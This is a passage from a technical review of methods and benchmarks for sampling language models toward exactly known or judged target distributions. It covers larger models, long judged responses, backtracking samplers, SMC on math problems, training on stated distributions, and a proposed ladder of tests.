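| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 37.5 | 88.2 |

For "it's not X, it's Y", the instruction has the lower reverse KL on both Qwen models. So the ranking for each pattern was the same on small and large models, and the average changed because the mix of patterns changed.

Gemma writes a Chinese character in response to this prompt about 90 times less often than the small model does, so its higher figures don't show that larger models are harder to sample from. Steering on Gemma also had only one of its two usual vectors, because the search for a refusal direction failed. Nobody has yet checked whether fine-tuning on exact samples still overtakes prompting on a large model.

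### Long responses and a judge

The other extension kept the small model and the same prompt but let responses run to 2,048 tokens. It used two behaviors that no text search can recognize: directly encouraging the user to commit suicide and falsely claiming to have a human body. Gemma-4-31B-it labeled the responses, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reviewed every positive label. A response counted as valid only if both judges agreed that it showed the behavior.

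The second judge matters because the behaviors are rare. In 3.4 million draws, about one response in 4,500 encouraged suicide and one in 1,200 claimed to have a body. If a single judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 31% of the responses flagged for encouraging suicide would be mistakes. Rejection sampling would then draw exactly from the flagged responses, including the mistakes, rather than from the responses that encourage suicide.

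All the methods ended up further from the target than on the main benchmark, even though many of the main tasks involve rarer text. No run with an explicit instruction to encourage suicide reached a 10% hit rate. Prompt selection again had a much lower reverse KL than steering.

Part of the increase is arithmetic. The KL of a whole text is the sum of the KLs of its next-token distributions, each averaged over the prefixes that the first distribution produces:

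KL(q || p*) = Σ E_q[KL(q(· | prefix) || p*(· | prefix))], summed over positions

A sampler whose KL grows by 0.1 nats per token reaches 5 nats after 50 tokens and 100 nats after 1,000, though it is equally accurate at every step. The KL per token is therefore a fairer way to compare tasks of different lengths. The total still matters because the number of draws that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with it.

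The cap on forward KL also matters more for longer responses. A cap of 50 nats per text allows an average of 1 nat per token in a 50-token response, but only 0.024 nats per token in a 2,048-token response. A sampler can therefore reach the cap on a long response with per-token errors that would add little to the score on a short one, and methods that differ a lot may all score close to 50.

How fine-tuning on exact samples ranks against the other methods depends on the required hit rate. The training sets contained 696 responses for encouraging suicide and 2,860 for claiming a body. With settings carried over from the main benchmark, training went through them 814 and 198 times, respectively. The models reached a 10% hit rate only late in training, after overfitting, and at that threshold the method wasn't effective. With a threshold of 1%, which means accepting that up to 99 outputs in 100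 are discarded, versions from much earlier in training qualified. Fine-tuning then had the lowest KL in both directions for claiming a body. For encouraging suicide, it had the lowest reverse KL and about the same forward KL as the fixed instruction.

### Backtracking on code and English

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB, their sampler that sometimes deletes its last token, on two tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model. These tasks had too many possible outputs to estimate the KL divergence from histograms, the method they had used for the three-letter task.

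In the code task, the prompt contains a randomly named Python function that appends an item to a list, and the model has to write a valid test case for it. A trained network supplied the value estimates, and both samplers used the true check at the end. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid outputs each, VGB matched the target's histogram of test-case lengths more closely than value-guided decoding did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two were about equal on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct outputs (37.4% and 37.0%).

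The standard errors of the two length scores are 8.0 and 6.6, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. With three independent measures, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about 9% of the time. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the synthetic tasks and has a plausible explanation. Test cases of different lengths probably differ in how hard they are to complete, which would bias a sampler that can't go back.

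The English task is to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". It needs no trained network. The estimate for a prefix of h tokens is α^(32−h) if the prefix contains no "e", and 0 otherwise, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. For value-guided decoding α makes no difference, and the method reduces to masked decoding. For VGB, α controls backtracking. If the base model gives a total probability s to the tokens that the mask allows next, a walk that moves at all (away from either end of the text) deletes its last token with probability

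α/(α + s)

With α = 0.5, this is 50% when s is 0.5 and 91% when s is 0.05. The walk therefore tends to back out of places where masked decoding would have to force an unlikely word.

GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of outputs and judged VGB's more coherent over a wide range of α. VGB's text also had a higher average log-probability under the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. We'd expect both results if backtracking corrects the distortion that masking causes. But neither measures distance from the target distribution, and a collapsed sampler could score higher on both.

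An easier version of this task, with a rarer forbidden letter, would give a proper answer. If tokens containing an "e" had half the probability at every step, only one text in four billion would avoid the letter, too few for rejection sampling. If tokens containing the rarer letter had 5% of the probability, about one text in five would avoid it. A designer could then draw thousands of exact samples, compare their marginals with those of both samplers, and check whether the judge's preferences agree.

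### Whether a closer match is more useful

Golowich and colleagues tested SMC on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The target was the base model conditioned on a correct answer. The value estimates came from a process reward model, a network trained to score unfinished solutions. They ran SMC with 32 particles and best-of-n with 32 independent samples, each 100 times per problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems, and the pattern was similar on problems from AIME, a harder competition.

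They then took ten of the MATH-500 problems and varied the temperature of the process reward model. A lower temperature makes its scores more extreme. For each setting, they estimated the χ²-divergence that appears in their bound and measures the error in the value estimates. A related divergence had predicted SMC's error on the prompt-switching task, but on the mathematics problems a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy.

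Golowich and colleagues suspect that extreme scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions, but also eliminate some correct approaches that the target would keep. Losing those approaches makes the divergence very large, but does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer.

For example, suppose a problem has two possible approaches, and the base model chooses each half the time. It reaches a correct answer 60% of the time with the first approach and 20% of the time with the second. Suppose also that the sampler uses value estimates only to choose the approach, and the base model writes the rest.

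| Value estimates | Chooses first approach | χ²-divergence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (0.6 and 0.2) | 75% | 0 | 50% |
| Fourth power of the exact values | 98.8% | 4.7 | 59.5% |

Among the base model's correct solutions, 75% use the first approach, so sampling with exact values produces the approaches in the target's proportions. Sampling with the exaggerated values nearly eliminates the second approach and solves more problems.

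Moving a sampler's outputs closer to this target need not make them less accurate, because the target contains only correct answers. A sampler within total variation distance δ of it is correct at least 1 − δ of the time. This bound is weak for samplers far from the target, such as SMC with a modest number of particles and a small base model. With such samplers, a user may gain more from dropping bad solutions than from keeping good ones in the right proportions.

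The experiment also doesn't test whether a worse process reward model would help, because changing the temperature affects only how far apart the model rates two prefixes, not which one it ranks higher. Ten problems is also a small sample, especially since Golowich and colleagues found the χ²-divergence too noisy to estimate on the prompt-switching task.

Some targets aren't worth matching at all. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared rewarding correct answers with sharpening, which makes a model favor texts that the base model already considers likely. One of their targets combines the two:

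p(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β), normalized

where r rewards a correct answer. On MATH-500, giving the reward more influence by lowering β made accuracy both higher and more stable. Training Qwen2.5-3B only to produce texts that the base model finds likely reached 63.5% at its best, but accuracy had fallen to 19.6% by the end of training. Training on correctness alone ended at 66.9%.

Mittal and colleagues trace the collapse to length. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so the most likely texts tend to be short. When they left the end token out of the likelihood, accuracy at the end of training was 60.0%. This problem would not appear in many exact tasks, because all the sequences in each task have the same length.

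### Training on exact distributions

Arabi and colleagues used tasks with exactly known target distributions for training as well as testing. Each prompt states a distribution and asks for one draw from it, so the target is the stated distribution rather than a tilted base model. One model has to handle many different prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct can usually name the distribution and its parameters, but it samples badly. For a coin that should land on heads with probability 0.005, it gives heads a probability of 0.678.

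Their method generates 64 answers to each prompt and rewards each answer by

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other answers with that outcome)

If an outcome's target probability is 0.3 and no other answer contains it, the reward is 0.6. If its target probability is 0.5 and 60% of the other answers contain it, the reward is −0.2. On average, training with this reward reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, moves the best solution by at most 0.016 in total variation.

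The training set had 80 targets from five families, including coins and Poisson distributions, and a run took about an hour on one GPU. The table gives the median excess total variation (the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get). The supervised method trains directly on the stated probabilities. The top two rows exclude Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes.

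| Test targets | Untrained | Supervised | Arabi and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters, same families | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |

Both methods transfer, but less well as the targets become less familiar, and their ranking reverses on the new families. The new reward's gains on those families were uneven, with the error falling from 0.606 to 0.139 for logarithmic series but rising slightly, from 0.615 to 0.623, for the number of empty boxes when balls land in boxes at random.

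The model also got worse at other tasks after supervised training. Its score fell by 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 23 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Training with the new reward hardly changed either score. But the supervised run used a learning rate five times higher and had no KL penalty, so those settings may have caused the drops rather than supervised training itself.

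Other tests came closer to real uses. After the model was trained on urn draws and on survey questions that stated the share of each answer, its error on a new task about book preferences fell from 0.48 to 0.15. When the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from context, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.11. In another experiment, the model had to name a random pair of siblings from a list of children, and training lowered the error from 0.57 to 0.36.

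All of these tasks have a limited set of possible answers. Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to later work, so we don't know whether a model that learns to flip coins correctly also writes a more representative range of stories.

### What exact tasks leave out

On an exact task, the reward tilt is correct by definition, but a learned reward model makes mistakes, and a perfect sampler reproduces them. Suppose a reward model overrates a certain kind of bad text by 0.5, and that kind makes up 0.1% of the intended target distribution. At β = 0.1, the mistake multiplies the weight of those texts by e⁵, about 148, so they make up 13% of the sampler's actual target. A less accurate sampler that happened to miss those texts would be more useful.

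KL and total variation treat two wordings of the same idea as separate outcomes, so a sampler that produces fewer ideas can score better. Suppose the target spreads evenly over ten ideas with 1,000 wordings each. One sampler picks the ideas in the right proportions but always words each idea the same way. Its total variation from the target is 0.999 and its reverse KL is 6.9 nats. Another sampler always returns the same idea but chooses evenly among its wordings. It scores better on both measures, with a total variation of 0.9 and a reverse KL of 2.3 nats, though a reader who wants a range of ideas would prefer the first sampler.

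We could have a judge sort texts by idea, then compare the histograms. Arabi and colleagues suggest using a measure of similarity between texts instead. The simplest version adds the average similarity between two outputs to the average similarity between two exact samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an output and an exact sample. The result is zero when the distributions match. The method needs no probabilities, but it can detect only the differences that the similarity measure captures.

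Small errors add up over long outputs. Long outputs also let the sampler vary where the text ends, and they leave more text that it can distort after meeting the constraint.

PosteriorBench lets a method build a new sampler for each prompt. Someone who deploys a model needs a single sampler that also works on prompts that weren't used to build it. An average over a few prompts can also hide failures on individual prompts.

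### What a result on an easy task predicts

A synthetic task usually removes some difficulties of open-ended generation, since the check is correct, the text is short, and the target distribution is known. If a method still samples outputs in the wrong proportions, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better with a noisy judge and much longer text. Xun and colleagues make this argument for their benchmark, but they allow that a method with a poor score may do well on particular behaviors.

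The argument is convincing when we know why the method failed. For example, masked decoding will distort most targets in which some permitted tokens are more likely than others to lead to valid text, however long the text is. But we don't know why steering can't produce the word "goblin" often enough, and steering still beat a fixed instruction on Gemma despite that failure.

An exact task can also be harder than the real one in some respects. PosteriorBench doesn't provide the graded scores that some methods need, and Dymetman's bigram model can't represent distributions that a large network can. Arabi and colleagues' experiments include a direct counterexample, a simpler reward that gives all 64 answers in a group the same score. This reward left the median total variation on the non-Zipf training targets at its starting value of 0.55. On the new families, though, it removed about 30% of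 the excess total variation, compared with 34% for their own reward in a matched run, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

Success on a synthetic task is weaker evidence than failure, because a method can succeed by relying on something that only the easy task provides. Arabi and colleagues trained one model on a single geometric distribution with parameter 0.551. Its median error over the 100 targets from new families was 0.397, almost the same as the 0.394 of a model trained on 240 targets from fifteen families. But most of its gains came from two of the five new families, one of which has a similar shape to the geometric, and it did worse than the untrained model on two others. It also had not learned to use the parameter given in the prompt, since its excess total variation was 0.44 when that parameter was 0.155.

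Passing a test on a task whose target distribution is known exactly is still useful, because it rules out bugs and shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. But it provides little evidence about how the method behaves when those assumptions fail.

### A ladder of tests

The tests on larger models and judged behaviors show why it helps to change one thing at a time. Steering and instruction swapped places in the average ranking between models because the patterns changed too. The judged tests changed length, labels and behavior together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the higher KL. The ladder below separates these changes as far as possible.

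| Test | What changes | What to hold fixed | What we know about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed strings | Starting point | | Everything |
| Longer strings, by recursion | Length | Markov base model, type of constraint, Z | Everything |
| Word constraint on a pretrained model | Base model and vocabulary | Approximate length, Z, yes-or-no check | Exact samples, estimated Z |
| Longer responses | Length limit | Model, prompts, constraint, Z | Exact samples, estimated Z |
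| Unseen prompts | Prompts | Model, length limit, constraint, trained sampler | Exact samples, estimated Z for each prompt |
| Larger model | Model | Prompts, length limit, constraint | Exact samples, estimated Z |
| Judge instead of text search | Labels | Everything else, including the word | Exact samples and the judge's error rate |
| Judged behavior | Behavior | Judge, model, prompts, length limit, roughly Z | Exact samples of what the judge accepts |
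| Learned graded reward | Tilt | Model, prompts, length limit | Exact samples, if the reward has an upper bound and rejection sampling is affordable |

To hold Z fixed as outputs get longer, the designer has to choose the constraint carefully. In 30-bit strings, a 14-bit motif typically has a Z of about 0.001. A motif has more places to appear in 60-bit strings, so lengthening it to 15 bits keeps Z similar, at about 0.0014. With real text, the designer can require the word to appear within the first 50 tokens and then raise the length limit. Z doesn't change, and after those 50 tokens the target follows the base model. Any KL that the later tokens add is distortion that the constraint didn't require.

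The test that replaces the text search with a judge is useful even though a program can find "goblin" without one. It is the only test that measures the judge's mistakes, including whether the judge makes more of them on a sampler's outputs than on the base model's. If the judge is unreliable even here, its labels for a vaguer behavior deserve less trust.

Each test should keep the same baselines and budget and use at least two hit-rate thresholds. If the ranking of the methods changes, the designer can return to the previous test and check whether the one difference between the tests explains it.

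Rejection sampling may require too much compute for long essays or stories, but prompt switching still provides exact samples with one generation each. These samples can be used to test a judge or a similarity measure before relying on it. The test compares scores for a fresh batch of exact samples with scores for a sampler that always returns one of ten stored essays. If the scores don't distinguish the two, the measure won't detect collapse in a real sampler either.
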